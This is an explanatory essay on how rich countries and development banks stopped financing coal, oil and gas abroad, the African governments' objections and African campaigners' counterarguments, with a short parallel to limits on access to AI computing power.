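# African objections to ending fossil-fuel finance, and what they suggest about limits on AI computing power

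## How rich countries and development banks stopped financing coal and gas abroad

Between 2010 and 2021, Western governments and the development banks in which they are major shareholders stopped financing most coal, oil and gas projects in other countries, citing climate change. They first limited finance for coal-fired power plants, then for oil and gas wells, and by the Glasgow climate summit of November 2021 for gas-fired plants too, with some exceptions. Many African leaders objected that this would keep their people poor, though other Africans, including environmental campaigners, defended it. The dispute is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because governments have begun to restrict access to the chips and computing power that AI requires, and poorer countries may raise the same objection.

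### Why a power plant often needs a public lender

A development bank is a publicly owned lender whose shareholder governments set its policy. The World Bank is the best known, and others include the African Development Bank and the European Investment Bank, which belongs to the member states of the European Union. These banks supply development finance, meaning loans, guarantees and equity for projects in poorer countries, usually on easier terms than private lenders offer. Export credit agencies are public bodies that help their own country's firms sell abroad. When a foreign utility wants to buy turbines from a German or Korean manufacturer, that country's agency may lend the buyer the money or insure the manufacturer's bank against default.

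A power station costs a lot to build before it sells any electricity, and it earns the money back over decades, mostly in local currency. Private banks are wary of lending on those terms to a state utility in a country with weak credit, because the utility may fail to collect its bills, the currency may fall, or the government may hold electricity prices below cost. Banks that do lend want faster repayment and higher interest, both of which raise the price of power. A development bank can lend for longer. It can also guarantee a private lender's loan, promising to repay it if the borrower does not.

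Campaigners for the cutoff expected that ending public finance would also deter private investors. Oil Change, a group that opposes fossil-fuel finance, said in remarks reported by S&P Global that the first signatories of the Glasgow pledge provided about $18 billion a year in government-backed support. It said withdrawing that support would "probably" prevent hundreds of billions of dollars a year in fossil investment, because private investors would lose the security that governments had provided. The figure is an advocate's guess, but critics of the cutoff would be unlikely to dispute that investment would fall. The Center for Global Development's *Climate Colonialism Update*, a 2021 commentary hostile to the cutoff, rests on the premise that poor countries rely on institutions such as the World Bank to finance their energy projects.

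A 2010 World Bank loan shows what borrowers could lose when development banks stop financing coal. The bank lent $3.75 billion to Eskom, South Africa's state-owned electricity company, mainly for a coal plant called Medupi. According to the World Bank's staff appraisal, *Eskom Investment Support Project* (2010), Eskom had 28.5 years to repay, with a grace period of seven years, and the South African government guaranteed the debt. SAnews' *Govt, Eskom, business welcome World Bank Loan* (2010) reported an interest rate about three-quarters of a percentage point above the London interbank rate, at which large banks lent to one another. By contrast, the bonds that South Africa had sold to private investors over the previous year ran for ten years and raised $3 billion in all, while the whole Eskom project needed $13.9 billion.

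Eskom was to provide 34% of that sum, the World Bank 27%, other multilateral institutions 19%, a climate fund 2.5%, and bilateral and commercial lenders the remaining 17%. The South African Government's *The African Development Bank (AFDB) approves €1,86 billion loan for Eskom Medupi* records that the African Development Bank had already approved €1.86 billion for Medupi in November 2009, again with a state guarantee. So public lenders were to cover nearly half the cost in the region's largest economy, which had good enough credit to sell bonds abroad. World Bank staff still described the Bank's role there as "lender of last resort", and a country that cannot sell ten-year bonds at a bearable rate has fewer other ways to borrow.

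### Coal, 2010 to 2013

Medupi was to generate 4,800 megawatts in the northern province of Limpopo. South Africa had run short of power in late 2007 and early 2008, and mining output fell 26% in the first quarter of 2008, according to the appraisal. Bank staff concluded that the country had no viable alternative to coal for its urgent needs. Of the loan, about $3.04 billion went to Medupi and its transmission lines, $260 million to wind and solar power, and $440 million to "low carbon energy efficiency", which included a railway for hauling coal. The Bank required Eskom to plan for sulphur-removing equipment on all six generating units, to be in operation by the end of 2021 unless the Bank agreed to a later date, and to report on the plant's water use twice a year.

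The World Bank's board approved the loan to Eskom on 8 April 2010. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands abstained, mainly on environmental grounds, according to the Mail & Guardian's *World Bank loan to Eskom welcomed* (2010). Ghana Business News' *World Bank supports controversial $3.75b coal plant in SA* reports that the US Treasury cited the plant's effect on the climate and said the loan did not fit the Bank's commitment to lead on climate change.

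When the World Bank announced the Medupi loan, it pointed out that coal had received less than 3% of its energy lending in the previous fiscal year, compared with 18% for gas (World Bank, 2010). That lending totaled about $8.2 billion, so coal received roughly $250 million. Medupi alone received about twelve times as much, which may explain why the percentage did not reassure the governments that abstained.

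A week after the vote, new rules for coal took effect. The World Bank (2010) had issued guidance in March that turned a 2008 policy into six tests for any coal power project:

1. The project had to bring a demonstrable benefit, such as fewer power shortages or more connections for the poor.
2. The country had to be receiving help to prepare low-carbon projects.
3. Planners had to consider whether efficiency and conservation could meet the need.
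4. Coal had to be the cheapest option after a full comparison that counted environmental costs, with no donor money available to cover the extra cost of something cleaner.
5. The plant had to use the best appropriate technology.
6. Staff had to develop a way of bringing pollution costs into the analysis.

A panel of three outside experts would review each project and publish its report, but the Bank would still make the decision. An outside panel had already examined the Eskom loan against the 2008 policy. Under the fourth test, if a cleaner plant cost more, staff had to look for donors willing to pay the difference, and coal could go ahead only if none would. In effect, a rich country that disliked a coal plant could stop the loan by paying for the alternative. Later restrictions removed, or at least greatly loosened, this link between refusing a coal plant and paying for a cleaner one.

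On 16 July 2013 the Bank went further with a new energy strategy that combined a goal of wider access to electricity with a limit on coal (World Bank 2013). It would finance new coal plants "only in rare circumstances", a phrase that NRDC, an American environmental group, quoted with approval. These would be cases where a country had basic energy needs, no feasible alternative to coal and no other source of finance for it. The World Resources Institute's *World Bank*, a statement welcoming the decision, noted that it followed President Barack Obama's announcement that the United States would not fund most coal projects overseas.

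The exception was deliberate. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, which reviews the Bank's work, had recommended keeping a rarely used option to support coal where the case for reducing poverty or emissions was compelling. Writers at the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, warned in July 2013 that ruling coal out altogether would harm development and set poor countries against rich ones inside the Bank. At this stage the argument was only about coal, the dirtiest fuel, and how narrow the exception for it should be.

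### Oil and gas, 2017 to 2021

The restrictions on oil and gas began with extraction. On 12 December 2017 the World Bank (2017) announced that it would stop financing upstream oil and gas after 2019. Upstream work includes exploration, drilling and operating wells, according to a Bank clarification quoted in the Bretton Woods Project's *As World Bank signals end of extraction finance, CSOs call for end* (2018). The Bank did not restrict downstream projects, which use the fuel, such as power plants. It also kept an exception for upstream gas in the poorest countries, if the project clearly improved energy access for the poor and fitted the country's commitments under the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

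In November 2019 the European Investment Bank's board decided to stop considering new finance for unabated fossil-fuel energy projects, including downstream and gas projects, from the end of 2021. Unabated projects burn fossil fuels without capturing most of the carbon dioxide. The bank had more than half a trillion dollars in outstanding loans, and Fortune (2019) described it as the biggest multilateral financial institution in the world. In the bank's own release, Andrew McDowell, its vice-president in charge of energy, called the policy a compromise after a long discussion.

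The bank excluded gas by lowering its emissions limit for power plants from 550 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour to 250, as reported in Balkan Green Energy News' *EIB adopts new energy lending policy, to stop financing fossil fuel projects* (2019). An efficient modern gas plant emits roughly 350 to 400 grams, and a coal plant about twice that or more. The old limit already excluded coal plants, and the new one also excluded efficient gas plants, unless the plant captured its carbon.

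National governments followed in 2021. Britain ended new public finance for coal, oil and gas abroad in March, and the French and Dutch development banks had also restricted theirs, according to *200+ CSOs Call on World Leaders to End Public Finance*, from IISD, a Canadian-based policy institute. In August the US Treasury issued guidance on how American representatives at the development banks should judge fossil-fuel projects. Trellis' *Why banning fossil fuel projects in Africa isn't a climate solution*, which opposes blanket bans, says the guidance limited all coal and oil power but allowed gas in poor countries in narrow, rigorously screened cases. The article describes this approach as more nuanced than some other rich countries' pledges and roughly similar to the World Bank's practice.

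Along with the Treasury's policy, a target at the US government's development lender limited how much gas it could finance. The lender, the Development Finance Corporation, had committed to net-zero emissions across its portfolio by 2040. Todd Moss and Gyude Moore, quoted by the Center for Global Development, calculated that this target left room for at most one medium-sized gas plant a year, worldwide, for about eight years.

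### The Glasgow Statement

On 4 November 2021, at the COP26 summit in Glasgow, the British government launched a pledge that combined these separate policies. The *Statement on International Public Support for the Clean Energy Transition* (Messetchkova, 2021), usually called the Glasgow Statement, committed its signatories to stop giving "new direct public support" to unabated fossil-fuel energy projects in other countries by the end of 2022. It allowed exceptions only in "limited and clearly defined circumstances" consistent with holding global warming to 1.5°C and with the goals of the Paris Agreement. A later version gives new signatories one year from signing and keeps the 2022 deadline for those who joined in Glasgow.

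This was the first international political commitment to cover public finance for oil and gas as well as coal, according to Human Rights Watch's *CSOs Welcome Political Commitment to End International Oil, Gas and Coal Finance* (2021). But several words in the central promise limit its scope. It covers only "new" support, which excludes existing loans, and only "direct" support, so money could still pass through intermediaries. Because it covers only "international" support, signatories may also continue to support oil and gas at home, a gap that Nina Seega of the University of Cambridge pointed out in comments quoted in Carbon Brief's *COP26* (2021).

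The signatories did not define the exceptions in the text, so each government had to write its own. One predictable exception was liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), a bottled fuel that replaces firewood and charcoal in kitchens. A spokesperson for the British presidency told Climate Home News (*'Huge blow'*) that the organisers did not expect the ban to cover LPG, and Britain's national policy already exempted it for cooking and heating.

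Counts of the signatories differ, partly because more signed over time. Worley, Adepoju and Gold (2021), in *Inside the COP 26 deal to end international fossil fuel financing*, counted 26 countries and institutions the day after the launch. On 13 November, the White House's *Renewed U.S. Leadership in Glasgow Raises Ambition to Tackle Climate Crisis* (2021) gave 25 countries and five financial institutions. The list under the later text, as Messetchkova gives it, has 34 countries and five institutions, and IISD's *Putting Promises Into Practice* gives the same totals. Climate Home News mistakenly named the World Bank as a signatory. The Bank is not on the list, and Worley and colleagues reported its absence at the time.

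Seven of the 34 countries are African: Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Gabon, The Gambia, Mali, South Sudan and Zambia. The East African Development Bank signed too. A British official told Worley and colleagues that these signatures helped to counter the idea that developing countries ask for fossil fuels in order to develop. The signatures are weaker evidence than the official suggested, because governments such as Mali's and South Sudan's do not finance power stations abroad, so they gave up little lending of their own and could still burn fossil fuels at home. Their support for restricting other countries' lending is still some evidence, since they might have received that money. But Nigeria and Angola, both large oil producers, did not sign, and within weeks Nigeria's foreign minister was calling the pledge a "huge blow".

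Several of the largest lenders also did not join the pledge, including China, Japan and South Korea, the main Asian financiers of fossil fuels. All three had promised that year to stop funding coal projects overseas. The African Development Bank did not join either, although one of its officials described the pledge as well aligned with the bank's aims. Juergen Voegele, the World Bank's vice-president for sustainable development, called it "very welcome", but the Bank did not join. It had made its own promise to bring its financing into line with the Paris Agreement by 2023.

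The World Bank did not sign the pledge, but the pledge still affected it. Governments that signed agreed to let it guide how they acted on the boards of multilateral development banks, and the signatories included the United States, Germany, France and Britain, which are among the World Bank's largest shareholders. An African finance minister who hoped to borrow from the Bank for a gas plant would therefore face directors whose governments had promised to oppose most such projects.

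### Energy poverty, and a parallel in computing

Most people without electricity now live in Africa. When the World Bank adopted its coal limit in 2013, it said 1.2 billion people worldwide had no electricity. By 2023 that number had fallen to about 666 million, some 565 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *Tracking SDG7* (2025), a joint report by the World Bank, the International Energy Agency and three other bodies. Even more Africans, about a billion by the International Energy Agency's 2025 estimate, lacked clean ways to cook and relied mainly on wood, charcoal and similar fuels.

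These two shortages make up energy poverty, and a power plant does not fix both. South Africa raised the share of households with electricity from 34% in 1993 to 81% in 2007. But its energy department surveyed 3,960 households in three provinces and found that newly connected families used electricity for lighting and entertainment and still burned firewood for heat, mostly because electric appliances cost too much to buy and run. The survey, which the World Bank reported in its case for Medupi, suggests that exceptions for bottled gas and for gas-fired power would help people in different ways, and that a government could reasonably want both.

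Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, also comes from a small number of suppliers. It requires specialised chips, which users can own or rent by the hour in someone else's data centre. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips, and a Taiwanese company manufactures them. Three other American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominate the rental business, known as cloud computing. A university in Lusaka or a start-up in Lagos that wants to train a large model must therefore buy from foreign companies, much as a utility with weak credit must borrow from foreign lenders. In both cases, a few foreign governments can decide what is available. This parallel is an inference from how the two markets work, and it is imperfect because a development bank that refuses a loan withholds public money, while a government that restricts chip exports stops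 a private company from selling to a willing customer.

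## The African governments' case against the cutoff

African governments objected to the cutoff months before the Glasgow summit. In May 2021 Yemi Osinbajo, then Nigeria's vice-president, asked the European Union, Britain and Denmark to reconsider their bans on fossil-fuel investment. *Osinbajo Urges EU, UK, Others to Reconsider Ban on Fossil Investments* (Elumoye, 2021) reports that he also named several public lenders, including the European Investment Bank. That August he made the full case in Foreign Affairs, an American magazine, in an essay that the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reprinted. African Energy's *Nigerian Vice President Osinbajo attacks rich world's divestment agenda* gives the essay's title as "The divestment delusion".

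Other leaders joined him around the time of the summit. Yoweri Museveni, Uganda's president, wrote a Wall Street Journal article in October headlined "Solar and Wind Force Poverty on Africa", according to Power the Future's *Developing Countries Don't Want a Forced Transition* (2021). S&P Global's *Africa embraces gas in energy transition debate amid fears of secure supplies* (2021) reported that on 2 November Nigeria's president, Muhammadu Buhari, promised net-zero emissions by 2060 and asked the world not to demonise gas. He called it a transition fuel, meaning one that a country uses temporarily while moving to clean energy. Two weeks after the pledge, Nigeria's foreign minister, Geoffrey Onyeama, standing beside the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, asked for American help persuading the World Bank and others "to go easy" on countries that needed gas for a time. President Macky Sall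 of Senegal then told a China–Africa meeting in Dakar that the pledge would come at a "fatal cost" to emerging economies, as Climate Home News reported.

African governments argue that Africans need far more energy than they have, and that gas does some jobs that solar power cannot yet do cheaply. They say burning it would add little to global warming, which other countries mostly caused. They also object that those countries still burn and produce gas, and decided on the cutoff without giving Africans a real say. The evidence for these six claims varies in strength, and some of the claims support gas-fired power at home but not gas exports.

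### How much energy people need, and which jobs need gas

Osinbajo began with how little electricity his region has. He wrote in 2021 that sub-Saharan Africa without South Africa had about a billion people and 81 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with 108 gigawatts in Britain. In *A Just and Equitable Energy Transition for Africa*, a speech to the Center for Global Development, Osinbajo (2022) put Britain's capacity at only 76 gigawatts, probably because his two sources count capacity differently. Even by the lower figure, Britain has about fourteen times as much capacity per person as his region.

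Osinbajo wanted this power for industry as well as for homes. In *Yemi Osinbajo on the hypocrisy of rich countries' climate policies*, a May 2022 article for The Economist, he wrote that Africans "need more than just lights at home", and mentioned data centres and electric vehicles. His goal for Nigeria was at least 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per person a year. To reach it, given population growth, the country would have to generate fifteen times as much electricity by 2050. Few opponents of gas deny that the need is this large, but they disagree about how to meet it.

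Gas plants are useful to a grid mainly because operators can quickly raise or lower their output as demand and sunshine change. Osinbajo said in the 2022 speech that weak grids generally have trouble once wind and solar pass about 15% of generation, but that a similar share of gas would let wind and solar exceed 30%. On this account, gas would help Nigeria use more solar, which he expected to provide most of the country's power eventually. As an example of what public lenders could do, he cited Azura-Edo, a Nigerian gas plant that a group of international finance agencies helped to build and that raised national capacity by 10%.

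Museveni (2021) was much less favorable to solar. In *Letting us use reliable energy doesn't mean a climate disaster*, he wrote that aid for wind and solar had left many Africans with unreliable, expensive electricity that needed diesel generators or batteries on still or overcast days. He argued that manufacturers would not invest without steady power. He wanted small hydroelectric and nuclear plants in the long run, with gas in the meantime.

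Maria Pastukhova, an analyst at the climate think tank E3G, disputed part of this in comments to Climate Home News. She said a fuel shortage was not why millions of people in Nigeria and Senegal lacked electricity. Grids often do not reach the countryside, and solar panels are cheaper and easier to supply there than new power stations and lines. She thought most businesses could run on local renewables too, except industries that need intense heat, such as steel and aluminium. The case for gas is therefore weak for electrifying villages and stronger for running heavy industry. The case for using it alongside solar on city grids was reasonable in 2021, when Osinbajo wrote that Nigerians could not wait for battery prices to fall, but it is weaker now because those prices have fallen a good deal.

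Solar power is a poorer substitute where gas is a raw material. Fertiliser makers strip hydrogen from natural gas and combine it with nitrogen from the air to make ammonia. A factory can instead use clean electricity to get the hydrogen from water, but this usually costs more. Museveni warned that African farming would suffer without gas for fertiliser and for moving freight.

The governments' strongest health argument is about cooking, but it has little to do with power stations. Indoor smoke from wood and charcoal causes early deaths, and bottled gas, which a country can import, avoids most of that smoke. The organisers of the Glasgow pledge expected to allow finance for cooking gas, but Osinbajo complained in 2022 that some funders still refused every gas project, even those for cooking.

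### How much the gas would add to emissions

Osinbajo and Museveni both wrote in 2021 that sub-Saharan Africa without South Africa could triple its electricity use, entirely with gas, and add only 0.6% to global carbon emissions. They probably took the number from an estimate by Todd Moss, an American critic of the cutoff. Axios' *The energy debate over "green colonialism" in Africa* gave it as 0.62%. A short calculation comes out slightly lower:

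- About 1.1 billion people using 180 kWh each consume roughly 200 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. A terawatt-hour is a billion kWh.
- Tripling that adds 400 TWh.
- At 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, the extra gas power emits 160 million tonnes.
- The world's energy emissions in 2019 were about 34 billion tonnes, so the increase is a little under 0.5%.

The starting figure fits Osinbajo's statement that the region uses less electricity than Spain, which consumes roughly 240 TWh. The world emissions total is 7.7 billion people multiplied by 4.4 tonnes each, the International Energy Agency average that S&P Global reported. World emissions have grown since 2019, so the African share is slightly smaller.

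The least certain input is the 0.4 kg, which applies to an efficient plant that uses its waste heat to drive a second turbine. Simpler gas turbines, like those at Azura-Edo, respond faster, which suits them to balancing solar power, but they emit around 0.55 kg. With 0.55 kg, the increase is 0.64%, close to Moss's figure. Neither calculation includes methane that leaks from wells and pipes, which traps far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide.

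The leaders' number is about right, but tripling consumption is a modest goal. It would bring the region to 540 kWh per person, little more than half of what Osinbajo wanted for Nigeria. If everyone in the region used 1,000 kWh and gas supplied all the growth, emissions would rise by about 360 million tonnes, or 1.1% of the 2019 total. If the population also doubled, as Museveni expected for Africa as a whole by 2050, the rise would be about 800 million tonnes, or 2.4%. Both figures are upper limits, since Osinbajo planned to rely mostly on solar. Axios also cited a longer-range estimate by the Wilson Center, an American research institute, that if Africans in 2060 emitted as much per person as Indians did in 2021, the continent's three billion people would emit as much as the United States did that year. The claim that African emissions are small therefore supports an exemption for the next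 decade or two better than a permanent one.

In 2022, the International Energy Agency found that burning 5,000 billion cubic metres of gas discovered in Africa would bring the continent's share of all carbon dioxide emitted to date to only 3.5%, as reported in Euromoney's *Calls grow louder for hydrocarbons to power Africa's transition*. The agency counted only discoveries that nobody had yet approved for development. Africa has more gas than that, since Nigeria alone has proven reserves of about 200 trillion cubic feet, or some 5,700 billion cubic metres.

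Burning a cubic metre of gas releases about 1.9 kg of carbon dioxide, so those discoveries would release about 9.5 billion tonnes. That is about half a percent of the roughly 1,700 billion tonnes humanity has emitted from fossil fuels. It fits a starting share of 3%, the figure Museveni used in *Europe's Failure To Meet Its Climate Goals Should Not Be Africa's Problem* in November 2022. Euromoney's starting figure of 2% is too low. Spread over thirty years, the gas would add about 320 million tonnes a year, twice as much as tripling the region's electricity would.

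### Who caused the warming

The small size of these additions suggests that an exemption would do little harm. Past emissions support a stronger claim, that fairness would entitle Africans to an exemption even if it did some harm. Osinbajo wrote in 2021 that the billion people in his region had produced less than 1% of cumulative carbon emissions. In The Economist he concluded that wealthy countries "cannot demand more stringent actions than they will commit to themselves". By that reasoning, Africa should have at least two more decades of gas investment, since Europe said it needed one.

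Climate negotiators use the term differentiation for this principle that countries share a duty but must contribute according to their responsibility and means. Osinbajo's figure leaves out North Africa and South Africa, which has burned coal on a large scale for generations. Including them brings the continent's share nearer to 3%. South Africa's energy minister, Gwede Mantashe, could not make the same claim of low emissions and argued from poverty instead. Speaking of protesters who called fossil fuels a killer, he told an oil conference in October 2022 that "hunger kills faster", according to Euromoney.

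### Europe's search for gas in 2022

Before 2022, African leaders accused rich countries of hypocrisy mainly for what they did at home. In a 2021 essay, Osinbajo pointed to Belgium, which had doubled its gas use since 1990, and to Germany, which planned to burn coal until at least 2038 and was building a pipeline for Russian gas. He added that European and American companies were developing gas fields in Ghana, Mozambique, Nigeria and Senegal for export to Asia and Europe, while their governments cut off finance for gas that Africans would use.

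After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, he had better evidence. In April Italy sought more gas from Angola and Congo-Brazzaville, as Africa Confidential reported. In May the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, said in Senegal that Germany would work "intensively" to support offshore gas production there. Sall said he was "dancing with joy". Germany had signed the Glasgow Statement six months earlier. Its climate ministry insisted that Germany stood by the commitment, and the pledge's deadline was still months away. But Aki Kachi of the NewClimate Institute told reporters that a deal would undermine Germany's credibility, according to Climate Home News' *African nations' dash for gas exposes division at the UN*.

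European politicians called the new fossil fuels a stopgap. They argued that blackouts could weaken public support for sanctions on Russia, and that faster growth in renewables would offset the emissions, according to News Room's *Europe's rush to buy Africa's natural gas draws cries of hypocrisy* (2022). This is a fair defence of buying gas in an emergency, but an African energy minister could make it with at least as much reason, because blackouts are routine in Africa. Ovigwe Eguegu, a Nigerian policy adviser, had been without power for seven hours when he asked Climate Home News why Nigeria should not use gas if Europe did.

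The contrast was sharper for coal, the first fuel that Western lenders had refused to finance. Osinbajo said in September 2022 that Europe's return to coal would raise the EU power sector's emissions by 4%. In October 2023 Mantashe said that the EU had increased its consumption of South African coal eightfold after the invasion and that Africa "should not be bullied" (S&P Global, *African leaders slam Western energy 'hypocrisy' but financing woes remain*, 2023).

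Museveni made the charge most harshly in his November 2022 article. He wrote that Western governments would now back African oil and gas, but only if the fuel went to Europe, and he called this "the purest hypocrisy". He got some details wrong. He described the cutoff as legally binding, though the Glasgow Statement is a political pledge, and the "vast" wind farm he said Europeans were demolishing for a coal mine had only eight turbines. But his main complaint fits what Scholz offered in Senegal.

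Europe could answer the charge of hypocrisy either by giving up its own gas or by financing Africa's, so the charge, even if fair, is not evidence that gas is good for Africans. Mohamed Adow, director of the campaign group Power Shift Africa, concluded from the same purchases that Africa should build renewables, because Europe would drop the contracts once it no longer needed the gas.

### Who decided

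In a longer version of his 2021 article, which the Uganda Mirror (2021) published, Museveni objected to being told that only certain new forms of energy were open to Africans while others remained "off limits". Osinbajo was more specific, writing in his essay that pressure from European shareholders was making the African Development Bank increasingly unable to support large gas projects. Onyeama's request to Blinken points to the same weakness. Nigeria belongs to the World Bank, yet its foreign minister thought the way to change the Bank's policy was to ask the United States. The Center for Global Development's *Nigerian Vice President Yemi Osinbajo on a Just Energy Transition for Africa* (2022) also criticised rich countries for making climate policies without substantive African input.

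This complaint has two weaknesses. Several African governments signed the Glasgow Statement, so Africans were not wholly absent. And a government that is refused a loan may still build the power plant with its own money or someone else's. Museveni's "off limits" is accurate only where a country cannot borrow elsewhere on affordable terms. That is true of many of the poorest countries, though less so of those with gas that foreign buyers want.

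In *Time for Africa to Assert its Energy Sovereignty*, Daggash and Ibrahim (2023) argued that climate justice should include the freedom to choose how to respond to climate change, as well as money for doing so. They proposed that lenders place no restrictions on oil and gas finance in any African country where electricity use per person is below the Modern Energy Minimum, a benchmark of 1,000 kWh a year. Governments would know in advance whether they qualified, and would lose the exemption as their countries grew richer. However, the rule would cover oil wells and export terminals as well as power plants, which goes well beyond what the argument from energy poverty can justify.

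### From the African Union's common position to Antalya

African governments made much of this argument in joint statements in 2022. In May, ministers from ten countries, including Nigeria, Senegal, Kenya and Uganda, met in Kigali and asked other governments to support gas as a transition fuel, with renewables and green hydrogen replacing it in the long term. On 15 July the African Union's Executive Council, made up of ministers from its member states, adopted a common position on energy. The position was that Africa would keep using all its energy resources, renewable or not, and that gas, hydrogen and nuclear power would play "a crucial role" in the short to medium term. Amani Abou-Zeid, the union's energy commissioner, said in the African Union's *Africa Speaks with Unified Voice* (2022) that the decision confirmed Africa's right to "a differentiated path".

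Despite the agreement, Africans disagreed about the position. Africa Confidential reported that African climate negotiators had resisted the draft, and campaigners at CAN Tanzania (2022) objected that it barely mentioned renewable energy. Abou-Zeid herself was more cautious by October, when she said that some countries might have to use fossil fuels "for now" but that no single solution fitted all, according to SABC News' *African countries to push common energy position at COP27*. The position has still lasted, and in 2026 African Union ministers approved an energy transition strategy in line with it.

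Since then the argument has widened from finance for gas to whether every country should promise to give up fossil fuels. The declaration from an African climate summit in Addis Ababa in September 2025 left out the promise to move away from fossil fuels that governments had made at the 2023 UN summit. Activists said the wording left room for gas (Climate Home News, 2025). At the UN summit in Belém, Brazil, that November, African negotiators wanted "wiggle room" (Climate Home News, *Africa wants wiggle room on energy transition as funds fall short*, 2025). One speaker told a press conference that "Africa cannot be talking about phase-out when it has not phased in". The summit agreed to set up a mechanism for a just transition but did not agree to phase out fossil fuels (Mongabay, *Fossil fuel failure eclipses Africa's wins at COP30*, 2025).

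Frustration with such summits led Colombia and the Netherlands to hold a separate conference on leaving fossil fuels in Santa Marta, Colombia, in April 2026. About 60 countries came. An adviser to a Nigerian minister told reporters that Nigeria's message was "phase down", not phase out, and asked for debt reform and help for workers who would lose their jobs. Senegal's only representative spoke of a "right to development" and said his country would use gas for power, industry and exports while it shifted gradually to cleaner energy (Africanews, 2026). *Colombia gets ball rolling on fossil fuel shift talks* (Parolin, 2026) reported that the conference produced no new commitments to phase out oil and gas. The conference took place during an energy crisis set off by war in Iran, with oil at its highest price since early 2022.

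That November, at the UN summit in Antalya, Turkey, African negotiators accused countries that wanted a phase-out of privately seeking petroleum supply deals, according to XOL Africa's *Africa Accuses Fossil Fuel Phase-Out Advocates of Double Standards at COP31* (2026). The complaint was much the same as in 2022. But the negotiators had not made gas a formal priority. Their three proposals for the agenda concerned money for adapting to climate change, trade measures such as carbon border taxes, and the Green Climate Fund, according to allAfrica's *African Arguments Interview With Dr Antwi-Boasiako Amoah Ahead of COP31* (2026). The summit ended without an overall agreement after the European Union, Britain, Panama and others rejected the draft, allAfrica (2026) reported.

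### Gas for use at home and gas for export

The six claims support producing gas for use at home much more than producing it for export. Leaders often speak of gas without separating the two, and Senegal's representative in Santa Marta mentioned power, industry and exports together. S&P Global reported in 2021 that Africa exported more than 45% of the gas it produced, and Climate Home News found in 2022 that companies intended much of the new production for foreign buyers.

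| Claim | Gas used at home | Gas sold abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Africans need far more energy | Direct support | Support only if governments spend the income on energy |
| Gas does jobs that solar cannot yet do cheaply | Support, strongest for heavy industry, fertiliser and cooking | None, because the buyer gets the benefit |
| Africa's emissions are small | Support, for a limited period | Little, because the amount burned depends on foreign demand |
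| Others caused the warming | Support | Some, as a claim to income, though many buyers are the countries that caused it |
| Lenders still burn and produce gas | Support, especially where they finance only exports | Support against a lender that buys the gas but refuses to finance it |
| Africans had no real say | Support | Equal support |

Osinbajo mostly made the stronger argument. He asked for finance for gas "for domestic use", and in 2022 he criticised policies that treated exploration for oil and coal in the same way as gas plants that balance a grid. The World Bank had made that distinction in 2017, when it announced that it would stop financing most oil and gas extraction after 2019 but did not restrict power plants. His objection therefore applies most strongly to the European Investment Bank's 2019 policy and the Glasgow Statement, which cover both extraction and power plants.

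Governments that want to export gas also argue that they need the money. The income could pay for power lines, schools or solar farms, but governments may not spend it that way, and Nigeria's record is discouraging. The country has exported oil for more than sixty years, yet an estimated 90 million Nigerians had no electricity in 2019.

In practice, producing gas for export and producing it for local use are hard to separate. An offshore field can cost billions of dollars, and a local utility that struggles to collect its bills cannot promise to buy enough gas to justify drilling. A foreign buyer can, and the company developing the field may then bring some of the gas ashore for local use. A development bank that wanted to help only African users could still finance the pipeline to shore and the power plant, and leave the foreign buyers to pay for the field.

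## The case for the cutoff, and the Africans who make it

Some of the firmest defenders of the cutoff are African. Mohamed Adow's group, Power Shift Africa, campaigns from Nairobi for renewable energy instead of new oil and gas projects. African civil society groups also run the Don't Gas Africa campaign. Daley's *The Fossil Fuelled Fallacy*, written for the 2022 UN climate summit in Egypt, sets out the campaign's case. These campaigners agree with African leaders that Africans need much more energy and did little to warm the planet. But they do not believe gas will supply that energy. They expect it to bring debt and pollution, and much of the fuel to go to Europe.

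### Public money and the private money that follows

Critics and defenders of the cutoff agree that private lenders follow public ones. The defenders want public lenders to draw private money into solar and wind power. A similar influence seems to have helped gas in 2025. That April the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, said the Bank would support gas in poorer countries. According to Zawya's *Africa's energy gap drives return of fossil fuels financing*, Mauritius Commercial Bank, a private lender, was among the financiers that then reconsidered fossil fuels. Africa's power shortage might have persuaded it anyway, so the timing is only weak evidence of the World Bank's influence.

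Daley argued that any investment in fossil fuels displaces investment in renewable energy. That holds only if the money would otherwise stay in African energy, and a lender that refuses a gas plant in Senegal can spend the money elsewhere. Climate Action Tracker's *Natural gas in Africa*, a 2022 study, made the more careful claim that funds planned for gas "could be channelled to renewables".

### Fields and power plants that may lose their value

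Investors call a gas field or power plant a stranded asset if it loses its value before it has repaid its cost. According to Climate Action Tracker, that loss can fall on African governments because they often have to accept "take-or-pay" contracts to attract finance for gas. Under these contracts, a utility pays for an agreed amount of gas even if it burns less. If solar power then becomes cheaper, the utility cannot switch without paying for both.

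Most of Africa's gas is still undeveloped. Daley cited estimates by Rystad Energy, a consultancy, that 63% of the continent's reserves were at the discovery stage and that developing all the known reserves would cost about $400 billion by 2035. Countries new to gas production might wait decades for their first income. According to Kenya Engineer's *African fossil fuels*, Terry Githinji of Oil Change International said at the 2025 UN summit that over 70% of the new oil and gas production projected in Africa over 30 years was at high risk of becoming stranded.

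Such estimates depend on how fast the world stops buying oil and gas, and the last two UN summits failed to agree on a phase-out. Salisu Dahiru, who headed Nigeria's climate council, said in Daily Trust's *Climate change* that ending investment would itself strand assets, because ships and aircraft would need fossil fuels for decades. By his figures, oil and gas brought in 95% of Nigeria's foreign exchange and 65% of federal revenue. A government that dependent on oil and gas would suffer if it stopped investing now, but it would also suffer badly if its customers stopped buying later.

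A power plant that serves local users does not need foreign buyers, but solar power may undercut it. A plant that runs mainly in the evening could keep its value for a long time if its contract does not require the utility to buy gas all day.

### Who gets the gas, and who gets the income

Adow told reporters at the 2022 summit that the enthusiasm for gas was "a trap to turn Africa into a gas station", according to Down To Earth's *History shows fossil fuel extraction in Africa hardly benefits locals*. Income from gas would also be spread unevenly, because five countries (Nigeria, Algeria, Mozambique, Egypt and Libya) held more than 90% of Africa's known reserves in 2020, by Daley's count. Most other African countries would have to buy the fuel.

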